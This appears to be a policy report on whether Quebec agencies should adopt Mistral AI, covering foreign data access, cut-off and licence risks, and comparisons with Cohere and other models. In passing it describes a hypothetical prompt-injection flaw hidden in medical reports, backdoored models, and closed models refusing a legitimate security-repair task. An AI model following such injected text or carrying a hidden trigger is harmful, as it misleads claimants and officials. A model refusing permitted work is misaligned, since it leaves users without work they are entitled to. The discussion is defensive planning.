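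The American cloud company is the clearest case. In June 2025 the French Senate asked a senior Microsoft executive, under oath, to guarantee that Microsoft would never pass French government data to US authorities without France's authorisation. The executive replied, "No, I cannot guarantee it." The Canadian law firm Osler points out that a provider can ask a US court to reject a demand that would break another country's law. But the court may refuse. In the 1980s, US courts enforced subpoenas against the Bank of Nova Scotia even though complying would violate foreign law.

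Mistral's European API is safer from US demands for data, but probably not immune. Mistral is French, but it offers its service from American data centres, has American customers and recruits in Palo Alto, so a US court could well decide that it has jurisdiction over the company. *Demystifying the debate on the US CLOUD Act vs European/UK Data Sovereignty*, a paper by another law firm, CMS, warns that cloud providers with US connections may have to disclose European customers' data. The risk also depends on Mistral's subcontractors. According to Schneider's *Mistral starts processing personal data in USA* (2025), Mistral handled personal data on Google's cloud only in Ireland until February 2025, when it added the United States. Mistral has since introduced the European API, but the agency should still check the current list of subcontractors.

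European law gives Mistral grounds to resist a US court order. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, a foreign court order is not by itself a valid reason to send personal data abroad unless it rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance. A 1968 French law also forbids companies from giving foreign courts certain business information outside treaty channels. A US court could therefore order Mistral to disclose a file, and a French regulator could punish it for complying. It is hard to predict which one Mistral would obey.

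The European API also exposes the agency to French courts and investigators, who can demand data from a company in France. Under Mistral's *Data Processing Addendum* (2026), the company follows the customer's instructions unless the law requires otherwise, and the law may forbid it to tell the customer when that happens. French law governs the addendum's clauses on sending data to customers in countries whose privacy protection the EU has not recognised as adequate, and French courts hear disputes about them. The EU's recognition of Canada covers only organisations under the federal private-sector privacy law, so these clauses would probably apply to a Quebec agency.

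If the agency runs the model itself, there is no supplier for a foreign court to approach. US authorities could still request the file from Canada under a legal assistance treaty, but that would involve a Canadian court and can take months or years. Canada and the United States began negotiating a faster arrangement in 2022 and had not concluded one when Osler wrote about it. The agency can easily lose this protection through its other software. If an officer pastes a claimant's summary into an email on Microsoft's cloud, US authorities could demand it from Microsoft.

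The risk may be small for most files. The federal government and an article on Mondaq, a site that republishes lawyers' work, both found little sign of such access. The article also questioned whether data sovereignty should be a priority at all. Appleton cites more than 20,000 British requests to American providers in two years under a UK-US agreement, but this is poor evidence of how often US investigators want Canadian files. Those investigators would probably have little interest in a disability claim and more in records about defence contracts or sanctions.

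### Quebec's privacy assessment

Before a Quebec public body sends personal information outside the province, it must assess the effect on privacy. Section 70.1 of the law on public bodies' records requires it to consider how sensitive the information is, how the recipient will use and protect it, and which laws apply where it is sent. The body can go ahead only if the information will have adequate protection. According to the Quebec law firm Lavery, it also needs a written agreement that takes the assessment's results into account, and it must take similar steps before hiring a supplier outside Quebec to handle personal information for it.

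The agency clearly needs this assessment for the European API. The legal part would probably be favourable, because the GDPR is strict and Quebec borrowed many ideas from it when it reformed its privacy law in 2021. The agency would still have to look at subcontractors in other countries and account data that Mistral may keep outside Europe.

Storing information in an American cloud provider's Canadian data centre can still mean sending it outside Quebec, for example to Toronto. Under the province's similar law for private companies, sending information to another province counts as a transfer, and so does giving someone outside Quebec remote access to it (BLG, 2022). An agency would be wise to apply the same reasoning to its own files. If an administrator in Seattle can open a medical report stored in Montreal, the assessment should cover US law.

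Running the model in-house doesn't avoid the paperwork entirely, because the assessment Quebec requires for new systems also covers systems an agency develops itself, according to an official summary from Publications du Québec. Transfers can also become an issue again, for instance if an engineer in Paris logs in to fix a fault and can see claimants' files.

These rules do not ban foreign suppliers. They require the agency to examine foreign law before it signs a contract.

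### When a government orders a cut-off

The US order against Anthropic in June 2026 showed how quickly customers can lose access to a hosted model. According to ActuIA, a French AI news site, the White House adviser David Sacks said that before the order, officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive to fix a flaw or withdraw the model, and that he refused. Anthropic disputes this. If Sacks is right, a government may cut off customers abroad because of a safety dispute that doesn't involve them.

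An order to Mistral would immediately stop the agency's assistant if it relied on the European API. France could in principle issue such an order, because EU export rules let a member state restrict sensitive technology on grounds of public security. US law might also matter. ConductAtlas, a site that archives companies' terms, quotes a clause from September 2026 in which Mistral's customers agree to obey applicable export and sanctions laws, "including those of the European Union, the United States, and Singapore". An agency that chose Mistral to avoid American export controls would therefore still be promising to follow them wherever they apply.

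European safety rules are another possible cause. Mistral's *Additional Terms* (2025) let the company withdraw a model with "systemic risk", an EU legal category for the most capable models, if it judges the risk unacceptable. It has to give reasonable notice unless a regulator demands faster action. EU law presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations. Large 4's total can be roughly estimated from the 4,000 chips and two months that Franzen reported, assuming that each chip managed 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second:

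4,000 chips × 60 days × 86,400 seconds a day × 10¹⁵ ≈ 2 × 10²⁵

The real figure could easily be half or double that, but Mistral's flagship probably belongs in the category.

An agency that uses Mistral's model through an American cloud could lose access if the US government ordered the cloud company to stop service or the French government ordered Mistral to. The agency's right to use the model also ends automatically if the contract between the two companies ends. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 2% chance each year that Washington orders a cut-off and, independently, a 2% chance that Paris does. An agency that needs both suppliers has about a 4% chance of losing its model in a given year. An agency with two separate services, either of which could do the job, has a 0.04% chance of losing both. A French model is therefore more useful as a backup for an American service than when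 it runs on one.

The agency could also rent machines from an American cloud company and install a downloaded model on them itself. It would still lose the machines in a cut-off, but it could install the model elsewhere if it had kept a copy of the weights outside that company's cloud.

The model would keep working on the agency's own servers after an order from either country. The agency might lose access to new versions, technical help and replacement chips, but it would have months or years to find an alternative before these losses caused problems.

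### When Mistral is sold or changes its terms

Mistral promises on its home page, "We make the models. You keep them." This is broadly true of models that customers download under an open licence. Small 4, for example, is released under Apache 2.0, which grants an "irrevocable" copyright licence, so a new owner of Mistral could not withdraw it from anyone using the model. The new owner could still put later versions under a stricter licence or stop publishing weights.

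Other Mistral licences are narrower. One on the model-sharing site Hugging Face excludes any company with monthly revenue above $20 million, and the limit also covers modified copies of the model. Larger companies have to ask Mistral for a commercial licence, which it may refuse. The limit would exclude Hydro-Québec, the province's electricity company, but it is unclear how it applies to an agency that has a budget and no revenue. Before the agency builds anything on a model, its lawyers should check who may use the model and what could end the licence.

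The promise is weaker for customers who receive a private copy of a model under the partner terms. They must keep the weights confidential. When the agreement ends, they have seven days to destroy every copy, including versions they have customised. An agency that spent a year fine-tuning such a model could lose its customised version if a dispute between its reseller and Mistral ended the agreement.

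Mistral may also audit some customers. Under terms that Mistral (2026) published in March for paying customers who run its products on their own machines, it may do so once a year, on ten business days' notice, with access to their premises and computer systems. Customers who pay by usage must also send quarterly reports. A software supplier has good reasons to ask for this, but it is odd for a public body seeking sovereignty to open its systems to a foreign company's auditor.

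The European API depends most on who owns Mistral. If an American buyer acquired the company, the service would fall much more clearly under the CLOUD Act. The French government can block foreign takeovers in sensitive fields such as AI, which makes such a sale less likely, but it would decide according to French interests. Even without a sale, Mistral can change the API's terms. The September terms, as quoted by ConductAtlas, treat a customer's "continued use" after an update as acceptance. If Mistral adds a subcontractor, the customer has ten days to object and can do so only on data protection grounds. If they can't agree, Mistral may end the contract.

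The partner terms give users of the American cloud at least six months' notice before Mistral discontinues a product. Some API customers have had three months or less, but six months is still a short time for a government to choose and buy a replacement.

These are all standard terms, and a provincial government should be able to negotiate better ones, though a small municipality probably could not. A province could ask to keep its customised model after the contract ends, to choose the auditor and to have disputes heard in Quebec.

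### When someone finds a serious flaw

Suppose a researcher discovers that hidden text in a medical report can make the model omit important facts from its summary. Anyone who sends the agency a document, including a claimant, could exploit this.

Mistral could add a filter to its API or replace the model, and the agency would be protected without doing anything. The agency would not control when this happened, and the fix might change the model's other answers. If the agency used the American cloud, it would also have to send its questions to a second company, and the fix might have to go through that company first.

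If the agency ran the assistant on its own servers, it might not hear about the flaw unless an employee followed security news. It would have to obtain or write a fix, install it and repeat its tests. But it could disconnect the assistant within minutes, keep an earlier version in service, or let the assistant read only documents from trusted hospitals while it worked on the problem.

| Event | Mistral's API in Europe | American company's data centre in Canada | Agency's own servers |
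|---|---|---|---|
| A foreign court demands data | French courts can compel Mistral, and US courts may be able to | US courts can compel the cloud company | Foreign authorities have to go through Canada |
| A government orders a cut-off | The assistant stops | An order from either the US or France can stop the assistant | The assistant keeps working, but updates and new chips may stop |
| Mistral is sold or changes its terms | The new owner or terms apply if the agency continues | The service can end with the companies' contract | The existing copy stays under its licence, but later versions may not |
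| Someone finds a serious flaw | Mistral repairs it | Mistral and the cloud company repair it | The agency has to notice and repair it, but can disconnect at once |

The agency's own servers are the better choice for the first three events. They are better for the fourth only if the agency has competent staff. A badly maintained server in Quebec City could easily put claimants' medical records at greater risk than the CLOUD Act does.

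### Who keeps the model safe?

An agency that runs the model itself has to do the testing and monitoring that a supplier would otherwise share. Under the Additional Terms, Mistral is responsible for its own models, and customers are responsible for what they build with them. Mistral also says it does not supply "high-risk" systems, an EU category that includes many systems for deciding who qualifies for public benefits. EU law would not normally apply to a Quebec agency serving people in Quebec, but the category is a useful warning because a mistake in a disability claim can leave someone without rent money.

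When the agency tests the model on old claims, it should compare results between English and French files and across different kinds of disability. Officers also need time to read the original documents. Quebec law requires a public body to tell people when it makes a decision about them entirely by automated means, and decisions are close to fully automated when an officer approves every summary without reading it.

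Employees can misuse the system too. A clerk might ask for an ex-partner's medical history or use the model to write convincing fraudulent emails. Mistral automatically monitors its API for abuse unless a customer has turned on zero data retention. When the agency runs the model on its own servers, it has to record who asked for what and review the records. They will contain sensitive information, so it also has to protect them and eventually delete them.

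The model's training offers some protection. In Mistral's test, Large 4 refused 96.6% of harmful requests about cyberattacks on average, the highest rate among the open models that Mistral compared. Kimi K3 refused 94% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused 51%. However, the test covers only one kind of misuse, and anyone who holds the weights can retrain the model to refuse less. An agency could also weaken the model's refusals by accident, since fine-tuning on harmless examples can have that effect.

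Customers can add a second model that checks requests and answers. In August 2026 Mistral released one called Shieldstral, with three billion parameters and open weights. It is small enough to run beside the main model at little extra cost. It will miss some harmful requests and block some legitimate ones. Blocked legitimate requests could be a particular problem for a benefits agency, because medical files describe abuse, drug use and suicide attempts.

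Mistral cannot recall weights it has published, which protects the agency from a hostile government or a new owner but equally protects a criminal who has downloaded the same model. Developers therefore have to do their most important safety work before release. According to Franzen, Mistral planned to test Large 4 for about three weeks with developers, cybersecurity leaders and government authorities before publishing the weights. The testing is a sensible precaution, but three weeks is short for a decision Mistral cannot reverse.

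An agency with an open-weight model may also have to decide for itself when to stop using it. If Mistral withdrew Large 4 as too dangerous, API customers would lose access, but the agency could keep running its copy. It would need someone qualified to judge whether the danger applied to a system that only summarises claims. Paying customers have to report serious incidents involving systemic-risk models to Mistral within 48 hours. An agency with only a free download has no such reporting routine and would have to create one.

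The agency can hold a model's weights without knowing what data the model was trained on. The European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* reports that Mistral published that model's weights but no information about its training data. The agency could test such a model for bias against claimants, but it could not search the training data for the cause or rebuild the model with the cause removed.

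### Chips, updates and scarce skills

Canada makes almost none of the chips that AI models run on, as the Government of Canada acknowledges in its AI strategy. Mistral's compressed version of Large 4 ties the customer even more closely to one American supplier, because it is made for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to Cornelißen. An agency can prepare for a shortage by buying spare chips and choosing a smaller model that runs on several kinds of hardware.

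Updates are a more frequent problem. The model runs on other software, including Nvidia's drivers, an operating system and the program that feeds requests to the chips, and any of these can have security holes. A server with no internet connection is harder to attack, but staff have to bring in and check every update by hand. The agency could pay Mistral or a local company to do this, though it would then have to control what the outside engineers can see.

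Skilled people may be the hardest part to secure. An agency whose staff work 35 hours a week needs about five people to have one on duty at all times, not counting cover for holidays and illness. A benefits office might need specialists only during working hours, but even two or three are a lot for a small agency, and they could probably earn more at Mistral's Montreal office. If one of two specialists leaves, the agency may have to choose between running an unsafe system and turning it off.

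Quebec could solve part of this problem by running one system for many public bodies. The province has already moved its digital staff under the Treasury Board, which could house the team running the system. Sharing it would spread the cost, but a single failure would affect every office that used it.

### Is a French supplier just another foreign dependence?

An agency that replaces an American supplier with a French one still depends on a foreign company. France has its own courts, intelligence services and industrial interests, and Quebec voters have no influence over them. Appleton accepts foreign providers as part of a sovereign system only if they are based locally, are subject only to Canadian law on data access, and are shielded from conflicting foreign obligations. Mistral's European API meets none of these conditions.

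One reasonable argument for Mistral is that France is currently less likely than the United States to use technology as leverage against Canada, given the trade dispute with Washington. This is also a good reason to have suppliers from more than one country. But the argument depends on a political forecast, and a government system may stay in use through several French and American elections.

Downloaded weights give an agency more control, because the model keeps working even if France becomes unfriendly, and the agency can hire another company to maintain it. Appleton's conditions matter much less, since Mistral doesn't run the model and has no data to hand over.

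The value of this depends on how quickly the model goes out of date. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests how well models carry out tasks through a computer's command line, Mistral raised Large 4's score from 28% to 41% in the about three weeks between the model's preview and the release of its weights. A software team with a frozen copy would soon notice that newer models were better. The benefits agency would suffer less, because summarising a medical report does not get harder each year. Its main worry would be attackers, whose methods keep improving while the model stays the same.

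Switching to another developer's model also takes some work. The agency could keep its documents, search software and test questions, but it would have to adjust its instructions for the new model. Fine-tuned weights do not transfer to a different model, so the agency would have to repeat the training, and it would need to have kept its training examples to do that.

An agency could test its independence once a year by disconnecting the assistant from every outside supplier for a week, then running its test questions on a competitor's open-weight model. If the assistant fails during that week, or nobody knows how to install the replacement, the agency depends on its supplier more than its contract suggests.

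## How does Mistral compare with Cohere and the US suppliers?

Mistral's best model does far better than Cohere's on independent tests, but the strongest American models are well ahead of both. Cohere has the better position in Canada. Its customers include large banks, and the federal government has been an investor since 29 October 2026. Canadian buyers with capable technical staff can also download an open-weight model, often a Chinese one, and run it without a supplier.

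### Cohere's business

Cohere started in Toronto in 2019 and sells much the same thing as Mistral. Its main product is North, a platform for building and running AI agents. According to *North 2*, Cohere's 5 October 2026 announcement of the latest version, customers can run it in a cloud, on their own premises or on machines with no outside connection. They can also use it with other developers' models, so Cohere can sell North to customers who prefer those models.

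Dina (2026) reported in *'Frontier fatalism'* that the company has 300 customers, 20 times as many as a year earlier, and that its annual recurring revenue grew by more than 165% in the year to September. If both figures are right and the growth was close to 165%, average revenue per customer has fallen to about 13% of what it was a year earlier. Most of the new customers are therefore probably small or still trying the product.

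Some of Cohere's customers are large, however, including RBC and TD Bank, the kind of Toronto bank Mistral hopes to win. Mistral could still sell to them, because banks often use several AI suppliers. In its definition of AI sovereignty, RBC stresses the ability to replace a supplier under pressure, which is a reason to have a second one.

*Bell, Cohere, and partners announce sovereign AI deal* (Digital Journal, 19 June 2026) reported that four Canadian companies were teaming up to build sovereign AI infrastructure in Canada. Bell, the telecommunications company, gives Cohere a Canadian partner for hosting its models, while Mistral's hosted service had no Canadian location as of August. Bell is also both a customer of Cohere and an investor in it, so its purchases are weaker evidence of Cohere's appeal than those of a company with no stake.

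Cohere's Montreal office is inside Mila, among the researchers Mistral wants to recruit. Cohere's chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, came from Meta and has long taught at McGill. The company also has a research project with Mila on Quebec French and an exploratory agreement with the province much like Mistral's.

Cohere is expanding into Europe as Mistral moves into Canada. In late October, Cohere was finalizing its acquisition of the German AI company Aleph Alpha and had just bought Aisle, a Czech cybersecurity start-up, according to BetaKit's *Canada to invest $1.6 billion in AI firm Cohere* (2026). It plans to have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin after the Aleph Alpha deal.

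### The federal stake

Prime Minister Mark Carney announced the federal investment in Cohere at Mila on the day Mistral released the weights of Large 4. The government will invest up to C$1.6 billion (about US$1.14 billion). Cohere hopes to raise as much as $7 billion in the round, at a valuation of $35.7 billion. It would not say how much investors had already committed, though its chief financial officer told Bloomberg that the first part of the round included "most of it". Schwarz Group, the German retailer that owns Lidl, is leading the round, and Nvidia is also investing.

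The valuation appears to include the new money. At that price, the full federal investment would buy about 4.5% of the company:

$1.6 billion ÷ $35.7 billion ≈ 4.5%

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026) lists the conditions of the government's investment. Cohere must keep its Canadian incorporation and headquarters, invest in Canadian research partnerships, and keep working with the Canadian AI Safety Institute. By 2030, it must also create at least 1,000 technical jobs and commit at least $1.7 billion to additional computing infrastructure in Canada. The government will pay in stages and receive regular progress reports.

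These conditions should keep jobs and computing in Canada, but it is less clear whether they will keep control there. A company can have a Canadian headquarters and a second one in Berlin, and the published conditions do not limit foreign ownership. A shareholder with 4.5% cannot normally block a sale alone, so Ottawa would need special rights in the investment agreement or would have to use its power to review foreign takeovers. Venture capitalists were still asking what control the deal gave the government and which milestones Cohere had to meet, according to BetaKit's *Why Canada’s Cohere stake has struck a nerve* (2026).

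The investment is probably the federal government's largest purchase of shares in a private technology company. Some policy specialists object to the government investing so much in one firm, or to it choosing which firms to back at all. Evan Solomon, the federal AI minister, has said that the government will take stakes in other companies too.

### Can Ottawa favour Cohere in public contracts?

The stake gives Ottawa very little financial reason to buy from Cohere. If Cohere made $1 million in profit on a $10 million federal contract, the government's share would be about $45,000. The political reasons are much stronger. Officials who compare bids from Cohere and Mistral will know that Carney said it was "in all our interests for Cohere to succeed", and that his government will have to defend the investment if the promised jobs do not appear.

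Cohere also becomes a safer choice for buyers who worry that a young company might fail before their contract ends. It can use the new money to hire engineers, buy computing power or accept low prices on its first contracts with a client. Mistral could face a tougher competitor even in tenders the government runs fairly.

Trade rules limit open favouritism toward Canadian suppliers. CETA, the trade agreement between Canada and the European Union, covers many federal and provincial purchases above set values, including many computer services. The threshold is a little over $200,000 for federal departments and higher for provinces. In covered tenders, a government must treat European bidders no less favourably than Canadian ones, and it cannot mark down a company established in Canada for being foreign-owned. If Ottawa gave Cohere extra points in such a tender just for being Canadian, Mistral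 could complain to the Canadian International Trade Tribunal.

The protection has gaps, because small contracts fall below the thresholds and governments can set the rules aside when national security requires it. Ottawa used that exception in 2012 for its email, networks and data centres, and could plausibly use it again for an AI system that handles sensitive files. A department might also require that no foreign court be able to demand its data. That would favour Cohere over Mistral's European API, but a Mistral model running on the department's own servers might meet the requirement just as well.

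Mistral could qualify as Canadian under the Buy Canadian policy through its planned offices, so the policy is a smaller obstacle than its name suggests. Procurement rules also don't apply to the stake, because the government is buying shares, not a service. Private companies can prefer Cohere for any reason.

Cohere's advantage should therefore be greatest in defence and security work and smallest in large, ordinary tenders. The government could make those tenders more credible by excluding the officials who manage the stake from the evaluation and by having reviewers score the systems' answers without knowing which company produced them.

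### Scores and prices

Artificial Analysis combines nine tests into an Intelligence Index, on which higher scores are better. The table gives late-2026 scores on version 5, the current version. The figure for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* (November 2026) and is for the model's highest setting. The figures for Mistral's models are from Artificial Analysis on 2 December, and the one for Cohere is from Artificial Analysis' *Cohere* on 25 November. API prices are in US dollars per million tokens, with the input price first and the output price second.

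| Model | Score | API price | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | $8 / $40 | Not available |
| Mistral Large 4 | 26 | $0.70 / $2.10 | Open, with a limit on selling access |
| Cohere Command A+ | 6 | Listed as $0 | Open, Apache 2.0 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 5 | $1.50 / $7.50 | Open, modified MIT licence |
| Mistral Small 4 | 4 | $0.15 / $0.60 | Open, Apache 2.0 |

Mistral's flagship is 39 points behind Fable, the best American model, and 20 ahead of Cohere's best. Other American models are also ahead of Mistral's. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second in November, and Anthropic's cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 in late October.

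Mistral's lead over Cohere depends entirely on Large 4. Cohere's Command A+, released in May, has 218 billion parameters, about a fifth as many as Large 4, according to Artificial Analysis' *Command A+*, so it needs far less hardware. A customer who cannot afford the eight chips that Large 4 needs would choose between Command A+ and Mistral's smaller models, which score about the same as Command A+. Command A+'s Apache licence also lets a Canadian cloud company host it for others without Cohere's permission, while hosting Large 4 for others would require Mistral's permission.

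Older scores, from earlier versions of the Artificial Analysis index, make Command A+ and Large 4 look much closer than the current scores do. Downing (2026) reported in *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* that Command A+ scored 37 in May and Large 4 scored 38 in early October. Artificial Analysis published version 5 of the index on 27 October. About 60% of its tests are private or have secret answers, according to Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026), an automated French summary of an ActuIA article. On version 5, twelve models with published or promised weights lost 12 to 16 points, while Claude Opus 5.5 lost none.

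One possible reason is that developers of open-weight models trained them on material similar to the public questions. Another is that the new tests include more of the long, difficult work at which American models are strongest. In either case, the new version is probably the better guide for buyers, whose own documents and questions are not public.

Mistral's lower prices partly make up for its lower scores. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices about 15 times those of Large 4 for a customer who sends four tokens for every one received. The identity check of 50,000 tokens that costs a bank five cents with Large 4 would cost about 72 cents with Fable. That is about a minute's pay for an officer who earns $40 an hour, so a bank might be willing to pay it for fewer mistakes.

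Token prices can mislead, because models use different numbers of tokens for the same job. Large 4 cost an average of $2.06 per index task at its high setting. The previous Fable model cost about five times as much, at $10.85, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1*. But Claude Opus 5 cost only $1.10 per task at low effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1 vs Claude Opus 5*. Opus 5 would score less at that setting than the 51 it scored at its highest, but Mistral still may not be the cheaper supplier for a given standard of work.

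Mistral quickly reduced the cost of running Large 4. When the preview came out on 6 October, LeMagIT's *Open weight* (2026) called running costs the model's biggest weakness. The preview cost $4.21 per task, about twice as much as the version released three weeks later.

Cohere's listed price of zero probably reflects free but limited access to its API. A bank or ministry would normally pay for North, plus a private installation and support, so the listed price is little help in comparing project costs.

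### Where the gap matters

The difference is largest in work that takes many steps, such as writing software. FrontierCode 2.0 grades code changes on whether a program's maintainers would accept them. On this test, Mistral reported a score of 19.7% for Large 4, and Anthropic reported 49.1% for Fable 5.2 when it announced the model in November. Mistral also published blind comparisons of coding answers, in which graders preferred Claude Opus 5.5 to Large 4 on 78% of the tasks, a result Mistral had no obvious reason to exaggerate.

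Small differences in reliability add up over a long task. Suppose one model gets each step right 99% of the time and another 97% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the result. A user would hardly notice the difference on a one-step task, but over 50 steps the first model succeeds about 61% of the time and the second about 22%. Real agents can catch some of their own mistakes, but a company that wants AI to rebuild an old payroll system would still have good reason to pay for the strongest model available.

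Large 4's cybersecurity results are mixed. It scored 51% on Artificial Analysis' index of defensive security work, behind open-weight models from Xiaomi (56%) and DeepSeek (57%). But it beat several leading closed models on one test, in which a model must reproduce and then repair a real flaw. Maier explains that some of those models scored near zero because they refused the task. A security team may therefore get more use from a weaker model that will do the work, at least until the American developers relax their safeguards for approved customers.

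The gap matters much less for short, routine jobs. Many models can classify letters, pull names out of forms and summarise a few pages well enough, particularly when retrieval supplies the facts. An employee can usually check the result quickly.

Artificial Analysis' *Cohere launches open weights model Command A+* (2026) reports that Command A+ was the best model at avoiding made-up answers on a difficult knowledge test. It answered only 9% of the questions correctly, but it declined to answer 86% of the rest, so it gave wrong answers to about 13% of all the questions. In a government office, where the system looks up rules in official documents, a model that declines to answer when it cannot find the information may be more useful than one with a higher overall score.

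Command A+ is also quick, taking about three minutes per index task, compared with 15 for Large 4 at its high setting. Long waits matter little for an overnight job, but they could make an assistant useless to someone answering the phone.

### What the scores leave out

None of the nine tests in the index is specifically about French, let alone Quebec French. Mistral describes Large 4 as fluent in more than 160 languages, and Cohere is working on Quebec French with Mila, but a Quebec agency can't tell from either fact which model will understand its clients better. At least four of the tests cover software, physics or scientific computing, which few provincial offices need. The tests of document reading, knowledge work and office software are more relevant, and a buyer should look at those results before relying on the overall score.

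The index also tests general models, while Mistral and Cohere both sell customised systems. A small model fine-tuned on a bank's own files may sort them better than Fable does. Good search software can make a bigger difference than a better model, because a model can't summarise a page that the software didn't find.

Buyers therefore need to run a large enough test of their own. Suppose a Quebec agency asks two models to draft replies to the same 200 letters, and reviewers accept 92% of one model's replies and 88% of the other's. That difference could easily be luck, and the agency would need several hundred more letters to be reasonably confident that the first model was better.

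### Chinese models without a supplier

A Canadian organisation can run a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines without paying the developer or sending it any data. The best Chinese models are also stronger than Mistral's. Le Fil IA reported that the best open-weight model was 26 points behind the best closed model on the new index in late October. Since Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, that open-weight model must have scored at least 32, compared with 25 for the preview of Large 4. Mistral has probably fallen further behind since then, because Moonshot, a Chinese company, released the weights of its stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, as Sebastian Raschka noted in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026).

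Maier calls Large 4 the strongest open-weight model from outside China, but its lead over American open-weight models is narrow. The preview tied with Meta's Muse Spark Open in late October, and Inkling 2 Mini, from the American company Thinking Machines, scored 20 in November. Buyers who want an open-weight model from outside China therefore have some options besides Mistral and Cohere.

Janiewicz, Mistral's chief revenue officer, told Ang that a company needs not only a strong model but also the technology to deploy it and turn it into applications, and engineers to install it. With Chinese models, she said, "one, or multiple, of those components are missing". She is right that downloading a model does not provide a customer with engineers or with support when something breaks.

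But someone other than the model's developer can supply the missing parts. OCBC, a Singapore bank, runs more than 30 internal tools on open models, including DeepSeek. Cohere says customers can bring their own models to North, and Mistral hosts a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. A consulting firm in Montreal could also install an open model. Janiewicz also hears mostly from companies thinking of hiring Mistral, and companies that managed on their own have less reason to call.

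Her argument is strongest for organisations with few technical staff. OCBC, a large bank, can employ its own AI engineers, but a town of 20,000 people cannot, and the model would be a minor part of the town's project costs. The town would probably do better with a supported system built on a weaker model than with a stronger model that nobody there knew how to maintain.

Chinese models have political risks that support cannot remove. They may give slanted answers on subjects that the Chinese government considers sensitive. This matters much less to a bank that uses a model only to read invoices than to a foreign ministry that uses one to write briefings. A developer in China, or in any other country, could also train a model to behave badly in rare circumstances, which would be hard to detect.

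US action is another risk. On 22 July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that Moonshot had built Kimi K3 by "distilling" Claude Fable 5, or training it on Claude's answers. The US Treasury secretary threatened sanctions, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Experts doubted the accusation because Fable had been public for only a few weeks, leaving very little time to collect the answers, train a model and release it.

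A Canadian bank with branches in the United States would still have to comply with US sanctions after downloading a Chinese model's weights. Its lawyers might tell it to stop using the model, or at least to stop paying anyone for updates. Mistral can reasonably charge customers something for sparing them this problem, even if they could run a Chinese model themselves.

### Combining suppliers

Many organisations can use more than one supplier. A company could send its hardest tasks to an American model and the rest to Mistral. At the average costs that Artificial Analysis measured, 1,000 tasks would cost US$10,850 with Fable 5.1. Sending 200 of them to Fable and the other 800 to Large 4 would cost about $3,800. The real saving would be smaller, since hard tasks usually cost more than average and someone has to decide which tasks are hard.

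Sorting work by sensitivity, with confidential files kept on a self-hosted model, is harder because some of a ministry's most difficult work may also be its most confidential. To analyse a cyberattack on its own network, for example, a ministry might have to decide whether a better answer justified sending the material to an American company.

Each extra supplier also means another contract, another security review and another set of tests to repeat when a model changes. For a large bank, this extra work is probably small next to the benefit of having an alternative. A small agency might be better off with one supported system and a tested plan for replacing it.

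## Does Mistral have the record and resources to deliver in Canada?

Mistral has enough money to run a Canadian business, and it has signed agreements with governments and large manufacturers in several countries. It has published very little about how much those customers use its products. It does not appear to have a data centre in Canada or a plan for one. It also needs the same kinds of engineers in Singapore and Europe as in Montreal and Toronto.

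### Luxembourg, the closest case to Quebec's

Luxembourg signed a partnership with Mistral on 17 June 2025, about a year before Quebec's agreement. According to the Government of Luxembourg's *Mistral AI and Luxembourg enter into a strategic partnership* (2025), Mistral would open an office in the country, help create skilled jobs, work with public research institutes and help the state develop new public services. All systems would run on site to keep sensitive data under the state's exclusive control. The defence minister also signed a contract with Mistral to bring AI tools into the armed forces.

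Ten months later, Mistral's *Government of Luxembourg integrates AI solutions across government operations* (2026) still described the partnership mostly as a set of aims. It gave no number of users, identified no system in operation and did not mention the office. Work may well be under way, since this is a short piece of marketing and armies rarely discuss their software, but a company would normally advertise a good result.

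Luxembourg bought shares in Mistral in September 2026. Its ministers presumably had no serious complaints about the company, but they now have a financial reason to speak well of it.

Mistral's agreement with Luxembourg is the earlier one most like its agreement with Quebec. Both governments are outside France, use French and want more control over their data, and Mistral planned an office and work with local researchers in both places. Luxembourg's commitment was firmer, since its partnership runs for several years and included a signed defence contract. If the Luxembourg partnership produced no published results in ten months, Quebec's exploratory agreement is unlikely to produce any soon.

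Singapore is a more encouraging example of what can follow a memorandum. In November 2025 Mistral signed one with the Home Team Science and Technology Agency, which develops technology for public safety, to cooperate further on video analysis, robotics and cybersecurity. A year later Mistral opened its regional headquarters there. But the company had worked with Singapore's defence ministry since 2024, Ang reports, so the memorandum built on an existing relationship, whereas Quebec's seems to have started a new one.

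### The French state as a customer

The French armed forces have probably set Mistral its strictest security requirements. The armed forces ministry told Mistral in December 2025 that it had won a three-year framework agreement, according to Tech Newsday's *France taps Mistral AI for sovereign defence AI rollout* (2026). A framework agreement sets the terms for future orders, so it doesn't by itself show how much the ministry has bought.

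The armed services and several public bodies, including ONERA, the aerospace research centre, can order language models, coding assistants and software that reads scanned documents. The tools will run on the customers' premises or in private clouds. Planned uses include summarising intelligence reports, translating technical manuals and turning scanned field reports into searchable data. Tech Newsday gives no contract value or number of users.

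France had prepared for this by publishing a defence AI plan in 2024 with an initial €130 million, setting up an agency to lead the work and investing in a classified supercomputer. Quebec, by contrast, has just broken up the ministry that signed its agreement with Mistral. France also wanted a domestic supplier, an advantage Mistral does not have with the Canadian government.

Mistral's *French Ministry of Digital Transition* (2026) reports that the minister, Laurent Marcangeli, announced a partnership to equip 10,000 civil servants with Mistral's tools. The eventual goal is to offer le Chat, Mistral's chatbot, to all 5.7 million public servants in France, of whom the first group is only about one in 570. Mistral does not report whether all 10,000 received the tools or how many still use them. Continued use would be the more informative measure, because a ministry can create thousands of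 accounts in a day.

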